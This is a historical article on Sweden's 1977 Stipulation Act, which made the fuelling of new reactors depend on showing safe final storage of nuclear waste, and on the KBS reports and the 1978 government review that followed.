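# Sweden's 1977 Stipulation Act and the KBS reports: making reactor fuelling depend on proof of safe waste disposal

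## Spent nuclear fuel and Swedish politics before 1977

The Stipulation Act (*Villkorslagen*), a Swedish law of April 1977, barred the owner of a new nuclear reactor from loading it with fuel until the owner had shown how and where the highly radioactive waste could be put into final storage with absolute safety. The country's power companies responded with three reports, in 1977, 1978 and 1983, named after their KBS project (KBS abbreviates the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety"). The dispute over the first report helped bring down a government, and all six reactors that Sweden had yet to start eventually received their fuel. The law arose from a technical problem that nobody had yet solved in practice and a coalition whose members disagreed about nuclear power.

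### What spent fuel contains

The fuel of a Swedish power reactor consists of small pellets of uranium dioxide in long metal tubes. Only uranium-235 atoms split easily enough to keep such a reactor going. They make up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, so an enrichment plant first raises their share to 2 or 3 per cent. When an atom splits, it gives off heat, a few neutrons and fragments called fission products, nearly all of which are radioactive. The more common uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns into heavier elements, chiefly plutonium. The operator removes the fuel after three to five years. By then it is roughly 96 per cent uranium, 3 per cent fission products and 1 per cent plutonium, according to the Aka Committee's *Spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste* (1976), the English summary of a government inquiry into the waste problem.

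The 4 per cent of spent fuel that is no longer uranium causes most of the hazard, and some of it decays far more slowly than the rest. A half-life is the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, the fission products that dominate the radiation about ten years after discharge, have half-lives of around 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of them remains after 300 years. Plutonium-242 has a half-life of 380,000 years, so more than four-fifths of it remains after 100,000 years. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of over two million years.

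In its first years out of the reactor, spent fuel needs cooling, as well as heavy shielding against gamma rays, which pass through the body. Its heat falls to a tenth within a day and a hundredth within three months, but operators usually leave it in a deep pool beside the reactor for at least a year. Plutonium's alpha radiation cannot get through human skin, so plutonium does its damage from inside the body, and inhaling it is much worse than swallowing it. The long-term task is to keep a fairly small quantity of material out of air, food and drinking water for a very long time. After reprocessing, a year's running of a 900-megawatt reactor leaves two or three cubic metres of solid high-level waste.

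### Reprocessing and direct disposal

The Aka Committee did not regard spent fuel as waste, since its uranium and plutonium could be reused in reactors. Recovering them requires reprocessing, in which a plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in boiling nitric acid and chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the fission products. The remaining liquid, the high-level waste, still contains about half a per cent of the original plutonium. The plant stores this liquid in cooled steel tanks, and the plan in the 1970s was to dry it later and melt it with glass-forming substances at 1,000 to 1,200 °C. The resulting glass, called vitrified waste, would be put in containers for final storage.

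Direct disposal skips reprocessing and puts the spent fuel itself into final storage. Its main advantage is that the plutonium stays mixed with fission products so radioactive that thieves could hardly get at it, whereas reprocessing produces pure plutonium, the form a bomb-maker would want. But direct disposal wastes the energy left in the fuel. The committee estimated that recycling would cut a reactor's need for natural uranium by 30 to 35 per cent. It also raised the concern that plutonium left in the fuel could start a chain reaction in the store.

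Cost did not settle the choice between reprocessing and direct disposal. A complete Swedish reprocessing system, including storage, would cost about 4,000 million kronor to build, and a system for direct disposal perhaps half that. West German figures for the value of the recovered uranium and plutonium suggested that recycling would earn back most of the yearly cost. But the committee admitted that the industry had no firm basis for its prices, because no commercial plant was running. It knew even less about direct disposal, because nobody had studied it in detail.

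Persson (2014), in *The Division of Responsibilities between the State and Power Companies*, describes reprocessing as the Swedish approach throughout the 1960s and 1970s and dates the policy of direct disposal from 1982. But plans for reprocessing were already uncertain in 1976. The company that ran the Oskarshamn reactors had a contract with the British reprocessing firm that covered its needs until 1980, and in 1975 it had shipped 24 fuel elements to Windscale in England. The state power board, Vattenfall, and the private company Sydkraft had no contracts for the fuel from the country's other three nuclear sites, and the committee expected Western Europe to run short of reprocessing capacity around 1978 or 1979.

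### The Aka Committee and storage in rock

The government had ordered the inquiry in December 1972, and the Minister of Industry appointed its first members in April 1973. Gösta Netzén, a county governor, led the committee, which eventually had nine members, including members of parliament from all five parties. Its experts included the managing director of SKBF, the reactor owners' fuel company, which later housed the KBS project. The committee delivered its report in May 1976.

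It proposed storing the waste in a repository deep in bedrock that would need no guards or cooling. Swedish rock suits this purpose because it has been stable for hundreds of millions of years, and erosion has removed less than five metres per million years on average. Another ice age, or a war that ended technical civilisation, would change little at depth.

Water is the one thing likely to carry waste back up, so the committee proposed several barriers, which are layers that stop or slow the escape of radioactive material. Its "triple protection" consisted of rock that lets hardly any water through, glass that hardly dissolves, and a watertight capsule around the glass. A packing of clay could catch whatever got past these, and the rock would absorb some of the remainder as the water moved slowly to the surface. With several layers, one can fail without releasing the waste, provided that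 they do not all fail from the same cause. Most of these layers, however, depended on there being very little water around the capsule.

The committee was confident that rock would hold strontium and caesium, because they decay before the little water in ordinary rock can move much of them. It had no long-term observations of plutonium and the other heavy elements, so it reasoned by analogy. If they behave like the lanthanides, a family of metals common in granite, they will hardly move. If they behave like uranium, they can travel a long way in plenty of oxygen-bearing water, but hardly at all where oxygen is absent, as it generally is far below the water table. The most striking analogy was Oklo in Gabon, where a natural chain reaction about 1,800 million years ago produced a tonne and a half of plutonium, which decayed without spreading. Oklo shows that rock can hold plutonium, but not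 that a given piece of Swedish rock will. The committee's geological fieldwork was largely a trial of survey methods in one gneiss area, at Pellboda in the north. The committee concluded that this trial proved geologists could find rock without cracks or groundwater, a claim that later became important.

The committee asked for drilling, test shafts and long groundwater studies before anyone chose a site, starting near the power stations at Forsmark and Simpvarp (the Oskarshamn site). It also wanted a Swedish reprocessing plant by the early 1990s, a central pool for spent fuel by 1982, a state organisation for long-term storage, and a charge on nuclear electricity of about half an öre (0.005 kronor) per kilowatt-hour to cover the costs. It recommended further study of direct disposal, mostly by following what other countries did. Overall, it concluded that existing technology already offered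 "satisfactory possibilities" for handling the waste.

Sweden's first large reactor had started in 1972, and the committee did not expect to need a repository before 1990, so reactors would run for nearly two decades while the research caught up. All nine members signed the proposals, but Einar Larsson, the Centre Party member, added a statement. He thought the risks of handling high-level waste were still too great, and said the committee should have taken a position on whether the five reactors then running should continue to operate.

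### The reactor programme in 1976

Those five were part of a much larger plan. Parliament had stopped at eleven reactors in 1973, pending a fuller basis for decision, and in 1975 it approved two more. The Aka Committee listed the programme as it stood in the spring of 1976:

| Reactor | Net output (MW) | Commercial operation, actual or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Oskarshamn 1 | 450 | 1972 |
| Oskarshamn 2 | 580 | 1974 |
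| Ringhals 2 | 820 | 1975 |
| Barsebäck 1 | 580 | 1975 |
| Ringhals 1 | 760 | 1976 |
| Barsebäck 2 | 580 | 1977 |
| Ringhals 3 | 915 | 1977/78 |
| Forsmark 1 | 900 | 1978 |
| Ringhals 4 | 915 | 1979 |
| Forsmark 2 | 900 | 1980 |
| Oskarshamn 3 | 1,060 | 1982/83 |
| Forsmark 3 | 1,000 | 1982/83 |
| Forsmark 4 or Barsebäck 3 | 900 (at Forsmark) | no date |

The first five rows show the reactors in operation. Barsebäck 2 is next, and by the autumn it lacked only permission to start. The following six would have to wait for approval under the Stipulation Act or its successor, and the thirteenth never got beyond planning. Nuclear power supplied about 14 per cent of Swedish electricity in 1975. The government expected that share to reach about 40 per cent by 1985, while total consumption doubled. A halt in 1976 would thus have left most of the programme's capacity unused or unbuilt, with several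 of the reactors already under construction.

### The election of 1976

Until the 1970s there was little political disagreement over reactors, according to *Svensk kärnenergi*, a legal history from the Swedish radiation safety authority, Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten. Parliament and the public debated the early programme's military side more than its waste. *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, describes how planners counted spent fuel as an asset because it held plutonium for a possible Swedish bomb. Sweden gave up on building a bomb at the end of the 1960s. Environmental concern was growing at the same time, and Stockholm hosted the first United Nations conference on the environment in 1972. By the middle of the decade, opponents of nuclear power were making ethical arguments about the waste.

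The Centre Party, a non-socialist party led by Thorbjörn Fälldin, took up their cause. Fälldin first committed himself strongly against nuclear power in April 1976, when the party was polling near 20 per cent. On 25 August he promised to close every nuclear power station by 1985, and on 9 September he added that Barsebäck 2 would never receive fuel. In the election ten days later, the Social Democrats, who had governed for some forty years and backed the reactors, lost power to the Centre, the Liberals and the conservative Moderates, who together won 180 of the 349 seats.

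The Centre Party won 24.1 per cent of the vote in 1976, which was a recovery from its spring low but a point below its 1973 result. *Model or Muddle?* credits the change of government to the party's gain in popularity, but the two parties that gained on 1973, the Liberals and the Moderates, both favoured reactors. The result was therefore not a clear vote against nuclear power, although the issue may well have decided a close election by bringing lapsed Centre voters back. The new parliament did not share Fälldin's opposition to reactors.

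According to the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, which is not a neutral source, the Liberals and Moderates refused to form a coalition with the Centre unless it let Barsebäck 2 start, and the Centre gave way. On 8 October, a month after his pledge about that reactor, Fälldin presented his ministers to parliament in the new government's opening declaration, *Regeringsförklaringen 1976* (Fälldin, 1976). The Liberal leader Per Ahlmark was his deputy. Comments from agencies and organisations on the Aka Committee's report were due the same month.

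The concession over one reactor did not settle what should happen to the others, which the Centre could not agree to start and its partners could not agree to scrap. A law that made fuelling depend on a solution to the waste problem seems to have suited both sides, because they could hold different expectations about whether the power companies would find one.

### Conditions and safety cases

A law of this kind contains a prior-demonstration condition, a rule that an activity may start only after its operator has shown that a specified safety requirement is met. For example, before tenants may use the lift in a new block of flats, the owner has to satisfy an inspector that the brakes will hold a full load. The owner bears the consequences of doubt, because if the inspector cannot tell whether the brakes will hold, the lift stays out of use and the owner loses money. Under a speed limit,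 by contrast, a driver may set off without proving anything, and the police step in afterwards. The Aka Committee had proposed a mild prior-demonstration condition, that nobody should get a licence for a nuclear plant without an acceptable description of how to dismantle it. The committee conceded that such a description could only partly foresee future methods, so an outline would be enough. The effect of such a condition depends largely on how much evidence it requires and who judges that evidence.

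An operator often brings the judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose a school wants to send 200 children across an old footbridge on sports day. The school might argue that no more than 30 children will be on the bridge at once, because a teacher at each end will count them, and that the beams can carry three times that load, because an engineer tested them with sandbags last week. It would not be enough to say that the bridge has never fallen down. A sceptical parent can attack either claim, or ask what happens if the river floods. The argument covers only children crossing on that day, so it doesn't show whether a lorry could cross safely.

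*Model or Muddle?* puts the period that a safety case for spent fuel must cover at hundreds of thousands or even millions of years. Nobody can test a buried canister for that long before deciding whether to start a reactor, so the case has to rest on calculation, short experiments, comparisons with natural sites such as Oklo, and how well geologists know the particular rock.

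## What the Stipulation Act required

The Act came out of an agreement on nuclear policy as a whole, which the leaders of the three governing parties reached in October 1976, according to *Ansvarstagande i kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg* (Cramér, Stendahl and Erhag, 2010), a legal study published by SKBF's successor, SKB. (The study gives the year as 1977, but the Act was already in force by October 1977.) The Government presented its bill, 1976/77:53, in December 1976, and the power companies founded KBS that same month, before parliament had voted. Parliament passed the bill in April 1977 after detailed discussions, according to that year's *Nuclear Law Bulletin* from the Nuclear Energy Agency. The Act came into force on 17 May.

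### Which reactors, and who decided

Section 1 applied the Act to every reactor licensed under the Atomic Energy Act of 1956 that had not received fuel before 8 October 1976, the day Fälldin presented his government. Because this date fell half a year before parliament passed the law, an owner could not avoid the Act by fuelling a reactor in the meantime. The Act did not cover the five reactors already running, although they produced the same waste.

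Sweden already licensed reactors in stages. Citing the bill, Cramér and colleagues write that the authorities could at any stage withdraw a licence, add conditions or refuse the next permit. The 1956 Act allowed withdrawal in the public interest even without a safety fault. The Government therefore did not need a new law just to obstruct a reactor. The Stipulation Act added a condition fixed in statute, which a later government could not drop without going back to parliament.

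The Stipulation Act required a permit in addition to those needed under the 1956 Act and the radiation protection law of 1958. Johansson and Steen (1978) explained in *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*, which reviews the application for the State Power Board's Ringhals 3 reactor, that the reactor already had its approvals under both earlier laws, so the only remaining decision was whether it met the Stipulation Act.

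Section 2 gave that decision to the Government, though the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), the reactor safety regulator, could advise on the evidence. The section provided only that the Government *may* grant permission if the owner met the condition. On its face, this wording did not oblige ministers to agree even then.

The later nuclear law of 1984, like the Stipulation Act, leaves the final decision to the Government. Cramér and colleagues argue that what counts as safe under the 1984 law is therefore a political question, and that the answer depends on the majority in office when the application arrives. They cite earlier licensing decisions as support. The same reasoning fits the Stipulation Act, with the added difficulty that the governing majority in 1977 was divided.

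### The two routes

Section 2 gave a reactor owner two options, according to the unofficial translation in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), an English summary of the project's first two reports. An owner who chose reprocessing had to produce an agreement that "adequately" met the need for reprocessing the spent fuel, and also show how and where the resulting high-level waste could be put into absolutely safe final storage. An owner who chose direct disposal needed no such agreement, but had to show how and where the spent fuel itself could be put into absolutely safe final storage.

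The reprocessing route thus required everything the other route did, plus a contract. It was still the obvious one to try first, since the Aka Committee had based its proposals on vitrified waste.

A contract was not enough, mainly because the British company that took Oskarshamn's fuel had reserved the right to send the waste back. Swedish planners expected final storage to be in Sweden anyway, so an owner who shipped fuel to England would get the most dangerous part of it back some years later. Most Swedish reactor owners also had no contract when the Government drafted the bill, although negotiations were under way.

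The words "how and where" required the owner to show both a method and a place, but the Act did not specify how definite the place had to be. The Swedish text, which Fälldin quoted to parliament in 1979 in *Motion 1978/79:2716*, requires the owner to have shown *hur och var* (how and where) such storage *kan ske* (can take place). The owner did not have to build a repository, or even choose a site for one.

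The requirement could mean that Sweden has suitable rock, or that geologists have measured a particular body of rock and found it good enough and large enough. KBS's work fell between the two. It had geologists examine several areas, but stressed that they were not looking for a site to propose for the future repository. In October 1978 the Government took the stricter view and asked for a suitable rock formation of sufficient size.

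### What "absolutely safe" meant

The Swedish phrase is *helt säker*, which translators also render as "completely safe". Section 2 sets no radiation dose, probability or time period for it. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten's legal history, the requirement for a completely safe method may seem difficult to meet.

The section's wording suggests that the drafters wanted storage to be more than adequate. The reprocessing agreement only had to meet the need *på ett betryggande sätt*, which KBS translated as "adequately", but the same sentence required the storage to be *helt säker* ("completely safe").

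According to KBS, the bill's commentary on its clauses required a proposal to contain information detailed and comprehensive enough to evaluate its safety. The proposal had to specify the form in which the owner would store the waste, the design of the storage facility and the means of transport, which explains why the KBS reports cover tunnels, lifts and transport casks as well as the waste itself. These requirements did not specify how safe the proposed system had to be.

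Officials abroad, and perhaps in Sweden, read the phrase less strictly. The Nuclear Energy Agency's summary describes the owner as proposing "satisfactory conditions" for final storage and giving "adequate guarantees" about the waste, and it omits the word "absolutely". The summary is unsigned, but the periodical's two Swedish correspondents worked at the Ministry of Justice and at SKI, so the milder wording may reflect how Swedish officials understood the law. It may equally be loose phrasing in a short summary.

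If "absolutely safe" meant that no radioactive material would ever leave the repository, the standard was impossible to meet, and by KBS's own account its design did not meet it. KBS's first design put the glass in a canister of lead and titanium, which it assumed would stay intact for 1,000 years, though it thought the canister would probably last much longer. After that, groundwater would reach the glass. KBS argued that the waste would by then be far less toxic, that flowing water would need 3,000 years to dissolve a millimetre of the glass, and that the surrounding clay and sand would hold back most of what dissolved. So KBS must have taken "absolutely safe" to mean that whatever escaped would do no significant harm. The Government's refusal in October 1978 did not challenge this interpretation, because it concerned the rock.

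In practice, the standard was stricter than "adequate" but did not require that nothing ever escape, and the Government would decide exactly how strict to be when it considered an application. This made planning difficult for reactor owners, who could spend a great deal on geology and engineering without knowing how much evidence would be enough. The vagueness suited ministers who disagreed about reactors, because none of them had to concede in advance what would count as proof.

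### Barsebäck 2 and the Cogema contract

Section 3 was a separate clause for Barsebäck 2, which was already built when the coalition took office. The reactor could start without any demonstration about final storage. Its owner only had to produce an agreement that adequately provided for reprocessing, and had to shut the reactor down if there was no agreement after a year. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives the deadline as the end of 1977.

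Barsebäck 2 could run first and satisfy its condition later, whereas the Act required the other reactors to satisfy theirs first. The condition was also much easier, because nobody had to decide whether the glass would last or the rock was sound. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, the Government granted permission in December 1977, once the owner had presented a contract. KBS published its first report on 7 December, but the permission did not depend on it.

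The same history places the contract with the British plant at Sellafield, formerly Windscale, which may be a confusion with the older Oskarshamn contract. Whoever the reprocessor was, the deal only postponed the waste problem. KBS notes that under the Barsebäck 2 agreement the vitrified waste would come back to Sweden, no earlier than 1990.

The companies needed a larger agreement for the remaining reactors. In March 1978 SKBF signed a contract with Cogema, the French state reprocessing company, for 620 tonnes of spent fuel. Cogema would reprocess the fuel at La Hague in Normandy, in a plant called UP3-A that it had yet to build. The State Power Board's application for Ringhals 3 relied on both SKBF's Cogema contracts and the first KBS report.

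KBS expected the planned 13 reactors to discharge about 300 tonnes of spent fuel a year, so the 620-tonne contract covered roughly two years of the full programme. Over 30 years those reactors would produce about 9,000 tonnes, of which 620 is 7 per cent. Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, the first two reactors in the queue, would together take some thirteen years to fill the contract at the programme's average rate. Section 2 did not say how many years' fuel an agreement had to cover, so the Government also had to decide whether 620 tonnes was "adequate".

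There was also reason to doubt that reprocessing would remain available. In 1979 KBS wrote that the world's existing plants could handle only a small part of the spent fuel from power stations, and that political considerations, especially in the United States, made the future of reprocessing unclear. Sweden turned to direct disposal in 1982, only four years after the Cogema contract. A foreign company's signed promise to take some fuel was weak evidence that Sweden had a lasting way to deal with its waste, so the Act had to rely on its stricter demand about final storage for that assurance.

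### The state's liability

Under section 4, an owner who did not get permission could claim compensation from the state for losses from steps it had taken before the Act came into force, relying on earlier licences. This seems to cover money already spent on the reactor, but not the profit it would have earned. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, an owner could also claim without a formal refusal if the Act's terms had in practice forced it to give up applying.

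The Stipulation Act made compensation a legal right for the first time. When parliament passed the 1956 Act, the minister responsible saw no need for a general rule on compensation, and thought the state should consider a case individually if paying nothing would be plainly unfair.

Under an ordinary prior-demonstration condition, an owner who cannot provide the required proof loses the investment. Under the compensation clause, the owner still had to provide the proof, but taxpayers would bear a good part of the loss if it failed. Several reactors were under construction, so refusing them all would have been very expensive. For Ringhals 3, the claimant would have been the State Power Board, so the state would have been compensating itself.

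The clause made a refusal fairer to companies that had built in good faith, and so perhaps easier for a minister to defend. But it also gave every minister, including those who wanted the reactors stopped, a financial reason to avoid a final refusal. According to Cramér and colleagues, the state never paid anything under section 4. It did pay under a separate 1979 law, which halted further fuelling until after the referendum on nuclear power.

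### What the Act was for

The people who passed the Act had different aims, and later accounts of its purpose also differ. It may have been a way to stop new reactors without openly banning them. The evidence for this is mostly Fälldin's own record. He had campaigned on closing the reactors, and he and his energy minister both opposed nuclear power. An opponent could also always argue that a disposal plan was not "absolutely safe", as the Act required. When the Government had to judge the first KBS report, the Centre Party held that it fell short.

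The law as a whole was probably not meant to stop the planned reactors, whatever Fälldin hoped for. The Government's opening declaration contained no promise to phase out nuclear power or to stop building them. The Liberals and the Moderates wanted the reactors and were unlikely to vote for an Act that they expected to stop them. They later judged that the first KBS report satisfied the Act.

In 1977 the Nuclear Energy Agency took the Act at face value, as a test of waste disposal. It described the law as applying the generally accepted principle that whoever runs an industrial operation is responsible for solving the problems it causes. The power companies also acted as if the Act were a real test. As soon as they saw the bill, they set up KBS to show how and where the waste could go and to analyse whether the arrangements were safe. The commentary's demand for concrete designs also suggests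 that the test was real, since a mere pretext for refusal would not have needed them.

The Act's coverage is odd if its aim was to stop reactors from running without a waste solution. The five reactors already running had nothing to prove, although they added to the stock of spent fuel every year, and Barsebäck 2 had to prove very little. What each reactor had to prove depended on when the Government took office and what its members could agree on, rather than on the waste.

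That is the main reason to prefer the third account, in which the Act was a coalition compromise. Cramér and colleagues trace it to the party leaders' agreement of October 1976, relying on Evert Vedung's 1979 account, written close to the events. According to Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, the prime minister and energy minister opposed nuclear power while two coalition partners favoured it, so the coalition had to handle the question as a technical, scientific and legal matter to stay together. The Government also appointed an energy commission to examine alternative sources of supply, which postponed another part of the argument. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, an article in the American journal *Environment*, likewise places the Act within a political conflict that it holds directly responsible for the fall of two governments.

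The compromise account explains the special terms for Barsebäck 2, the right to compensation, and a standard that sounded absolute but set no numerical limit, all of which the other accounts leave puzzling. It also allows that all sides were sincere. The arrangement held until there was an application to decide. That winter the companies applied for permission to load Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, with the first KBS report as their proof.

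## The 1978 review and the Government's refusal

On 6 December 1977 the State Power Board applied for permission to load fuel into Ringhals 3, and the owner of Forsmark 1 applied in April 1978. The Government sent the first KBS report, later known as KBS-1, out for written comment, as Swedish governments usually do before a contested decision. Some 20 Swedish bodies replied, as did about as many foreign reviewers. Folkkampanjen's *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem* counts 23 foreign reviewers. Sundqvist (2002), in *Interpreting Absolute Safety*, draws on the replies of the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, the radiation protection institute and the state's council for radioactive waste.

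The Centre Party had the most to gain from a critical review. According to a history of the waste debate published by SKB, the party knew that parliament had a solid majority for more reactors. It therefore tried to have scientists settle the question, hoping they would find that nobody could meet the Act's conditions. Lars Norberg, who had quit as a technical director at the reactor builder ASEA, thought this a mistake. He argued in December 1976 that the Act left the future of nuclear power to a few technical experts who favoured it, and that it ignored every objection to reactors except those about waste.

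Swedish experts with no connection to KBS were also hard to find. The project had a budget of 40 million kronor for little more than a year, and it had recruited leading people from public agencies, industry and the universities. Sten Lindeberg, a nuclear physicist and perhaps KBS's harshest critic, claimed that nearly all the important bodies that approved KBS-1 had ties to the project, while the critical ones were independent. Lindeberg was hardly a neutral judge of independence, and such ties don't show that the favourable reviewers were wrong, but they do make agreement among Swedish experts weaker evidence.

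### The Inspectorate's opinion

The Inspectorate gave its opinion on 9 May 1978. *SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson 1998), a study the Inspectorate commissioned, summarises it as clearly favourable. The Inspectorate found that the design was feasible and used mostly known technology. It expected very small releases of radioactivity in the first thousand years. For later periods, it thought KBS had been so cautious that more realistic assumptions would give much lower releases than those in the report. It wanted further studies if the facilities were to be built. It concluded that KBS-1 met the Act's requirements on the matters it had to consider.

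According to this summary, the barriers give *betryggande* ("adequate") safety. The Act uses that word for the reprocessing contract, but requires storage to be "absolutely safe". If the summary keeps the Inspectorate's wording, the Inspectorate found the design adequate and then reported that it met the stricter standard. This makes sense on KBS's reading of "absolutely safe", but it would not persuade someone who took the words literally.

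Fälldin did take them literally. In 1977 he had said nobody could claim the waste could be stored safely, although he knew the Aka Committee and many experts did claim it. *Dagens Nyheter* ran the headline "Fälldin says no" on 13 April 1978, almost four weeks before the Inspectorate reported, so its opinion was unlikely to change his mind.

### Objections to the design

Most of the technical dispute concerned a chain of events in which groundwater corrodes the canister, dissolves the glass, and carries the dissolved material through the clay and the cracks in the rock to a well or a lake. KBS had estimated each step and calculated the resulting dose to people, so a reviewer could challenge any of the estimates.

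Lindeberg criticized the canister and the glass by comparing KBS's main report with its background reports. He said that the glass lacked the properties claimed in the main report, that the proposed method of making the canister was unworkable according to the background reports, and that the main report omitted their warnings about the strength of titanium. By his count, at least 13 of the first 66 technical reports described serious problems. He called the result a forgery, which goes too far, since finding no problems in 66 reports would be more suspicious than finding some. His narrower charge, that the main report hid problems the researchers had reported, is more serious, because ministers were much more likely to read the main report.

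Two foreign professors, John Winchester and Dean Abrahamson, took a more moderate position. They argued that KBS had not proved its case because questions about the canister, how groundwater would leach the waste and where to put the repository were still unanswered.

Ingvar Wivstad, who led the project, said that KBS had put together all the existing knowledge for the first time, but he did not claim a technical breakthrough. In the worst case, he said, people drinking from a well near the repository in 200,000 years would receive a slightly higher dose. He also promised better and cheaper methods before they were needed, which on KBS's timetable would be 2020 at the earliest. This was a reasonable answer for an engineer but an awkward one under the Act, because an owner who expects to replace the method before using it has shown that storage is probably possible, but much less about *how*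 it will happen.

The rock was supposed to delay any radioactive elements that escaped from the repository. Many of these elements stick to mineral surfaces, a process called sorption, so they move much more slowly than the groundwater. If groundwater took 1,000 years to get from the repository to a well, and sorption made plutonium travel 240 times more slowly, the plutonium would take 240,000 years. That is about ten half-lives of plutonium-239, so only about a thousandth of it would arrive. If sorption slowed the plutonium only 24 times, the journey would take about one half-life and half of it would arrive. In this invented example, a tenfold error in measuring sorption changes the amount reaching the well about 500-fold. The speed of the groundwater matters in the same way.

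The Aka Committee had been able to judge how plutonium moves through rock only by analogy with other metals. *Nuclear politics in Sweden* lists reliance on uncertain data among the KBS plan's shortcomings. It also describes an attempt at "scientific mediation", a way of interpreting the opposing arguments, and covers in detail a review by Winchester and Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist who defended the KBS report.

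Other critics complained about waste that KBS had left out. The journalist Sven Anér said it had avoided the hardest part of the problem, the alpha waste (material contaminated with plutonium and similar long-lived elements). Folkkampanjen objected that the report did not explain what would happen to the separated plutonium, since the industry counted it as fuel. KBS could reply that the Act only asked about the highly radioactive waste from reprocessing. That answers the legal point, but somebody would still have to use or store the plutonium.

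### The dispute over the rock

The rock drew more criticism than anything else in the report. KBS had surveyed five areas, with some boreholes down to 500 metres, and judged three satisfactory: Karlshamn in the south, Finnsjön near Forsmark and Kråkemåla near Oskarshamn. These areas consist of granite and gneiss, the most common rocks in Sweden, so KBS concluded that equally good formations existed elsewhere.

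At a conference of critical experts in the summer of 1978, the geologist Nils-Axel Mörner called it madness to put radioactive waste in bedrock. He compared the bedrock to a living body whose movements nobody could predict, and said present measurements were therefore no guide to its future behaviour. Geologists at the Geological Survey of Sweden complained that others had forced conclusions out of their data which they themselves did not want to draw. They also said that geology explains the past much better than it predicts the future. Bertil Ringberg, a state geologist at the Survey's Lund office, wanted Sweden to produce as little waste as possible until there was better evidence, and objected to geologists having to take positions under time pressure.

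Rydberg nevertheless told the Government's energy commission that geologists were completely united behind the KBS report, when they clearly were not. The critics differed in what might satisfy them. If Mörner was right about prediction, more drilling could not help, and it would be just as hard to vouch for a site for the waste Sweden already had. The complaints about haste and thin data were easier to address, because the companies could drill more holes and take more time.

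According to Folkkampanjen, the most serious criticism was that no bedrock met KBS's own conditions, which the campaign took to include an absence of fissures. The Aka Committee had encouraged the idea of fissure-free rock by claiming that geologists could find it. Löfgren and Andersson write that the attention around KBS-1 then made such rock seem essential to a repository. By 1998 it was clear that no such rock exists and that groundwater moves through fractures even at great depth. They add that researchers had come to rely less on the rock to hold back radioactive material and more on it to keep the canister and clay in calm, chemically favourable water.

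Many nuclear engineers thought the argument missed the point. Kåre Hannerz of ASEA held that existing methods would at worst expose a few people to radiation several hundred thousand years from now, a result that would look sensationally good for coal or oil waste. Gunnar Holte, research director at the state nuclear company AB Atomenergi, called disagreement among experts a myth. Hannerz's comparison is a fair argument about energy policy, but parliament had not asked whether nuclear waste was safer than coal waste, and the reactor owners had to meet the law as it stood.

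### Johansson and Steen's study

The energy minister, Olof Johansson of the Centre Party, ordered a study from two energy researchers, Thomas B. Johansson and Peter Steen. It was published in August 1978 as *Radioactive waste from nuclear power: approaching the Ringhals 3 decision*, and an English edition followed in September. Johansson and Steen reviewed the many comments on KBS-1 and recalculated the radiation doses from waste escaping the repository, using different assumptions from KBS's.

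A second calculation of this kind can show how far the result depends on assumptions about the canister, the glass, the water and the rock, though it cannot prove the first one wrong. This mattered more under the Stipulation Act than in an ordinary scientific dispute, because the reactor owner had to prove that storage was safe. If another credible set of assumptions gave a worrying dose, the owner had arguably not done so, even if KBS's assumptions were likelier. But a critic can always find a more pessimistic assumption, and if any such assumption were enough for a refusal, no owner could ever pass. The Act gave no rule for deciding which assumptions were credible.

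Johansson and Steen argued in *Svenska Dagbladet* on 2 October 1978 that interpreting the Act was ultimately a question of values, because of the word "shown" as well as the words "absolutely safe". Some experts accepted credible theoretical calculations as showing that storage was safe, others required experiments, and others required practical tests lasting several years. KBS had many calculations and some laboratory work, but nobody had run a test lasting years with radioactive glass in Swedish rock. Two ministers could therefore accept every figure in KBS-1 and still disagree about whether it met the Act, without either making a scientific mistake. The Government had said only that it would not interpret the safety requirement in an entirely "draconian" way.

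The study's selection of comments may well have been one-sided. An opponent of nuclear power had ordered it, and according to SKB's history the two researchers summarised the most critical of the comments. On 7 September *Svenska Dagbladet* ran a headline about sharp criticism of "the Government's experts", presumably these two. Their argument about the word "shown", however, does not depend on which comments they chose.

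### What the Government decided

On 29 September 1978 the Government announced at a press conference that it would not yet approve the applications. The formal decision is dated 5 October, so accounts of the decision give two dates. Sundqvist cites the later one, as do Löfgren and Andersson.

The Government found the reprocessing agreement adequate, which settled any doubt about whether 620 tonnes was enough. According to Löfgren and Andersson, it took no position on the KBS-1 method as such. It refused because the companies had not shown that there was a large enough rock formation at a depth of 500 metres with the properties KBS-1 required, and it asked for further geological investigation.

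Folkkampanjen describes the same decision as acceptance of everything except one point that the Government called minor. The two accounts are compatible. The Government did not formally approve the canister, the glass or the dose calculation, but in practice it accepted them by asking for nothing more on any of them. That left the companies with only the rock to resolve. The lack of formal approval helped the Centre Party, which could still say that it had never declared the method safe.

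The decision also settled how specific the owners had to be about the "where" in the Act. The Government wanted evidence about a particular body of rock, but it did not ask them to choose a repository site or promise to use the rock they found. They only had to prove that a suitable place existed. This was a sensible compromise, because 1978 was too early to choose a site for waste that nobody would bury before 2020.

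The Government asked for rock with the properties that KBS-1 assumed and set no criteria of its own, so KBS's safety analysis determined what the rock had to be like. This spared ministers from writing technical criteria, which they were not competent to do. It also meant that the test would become easier if KBS could argue that the canister and clay provided more of the protection.

The amount of evidence required was also unsettled. Folkkampanjen argues that real proof required shafts down to 500 metres and tunnels at that depth, which would have taken several years. The companies planned to drill boreholes instead. The Inspectorate, which had already found that KBS-1 met the Act, would have the decisive say on whether the new evidence was enough.

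Even a final refusal to fuel the remaining reactors would have left Sweden with about half the spent fuel expected by 1990. *Swedish nuclear prospects brighten but government decision awaited*, a trade article from October 1978, put the total by that year at 1,400 tonnes from six reactors and 2,700 tonnes from thirteen. According to the article, the KBS reports seemed to satisfy the Act, so the refusal may have surprised people in the industry abroad.

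### The fall of the coalition

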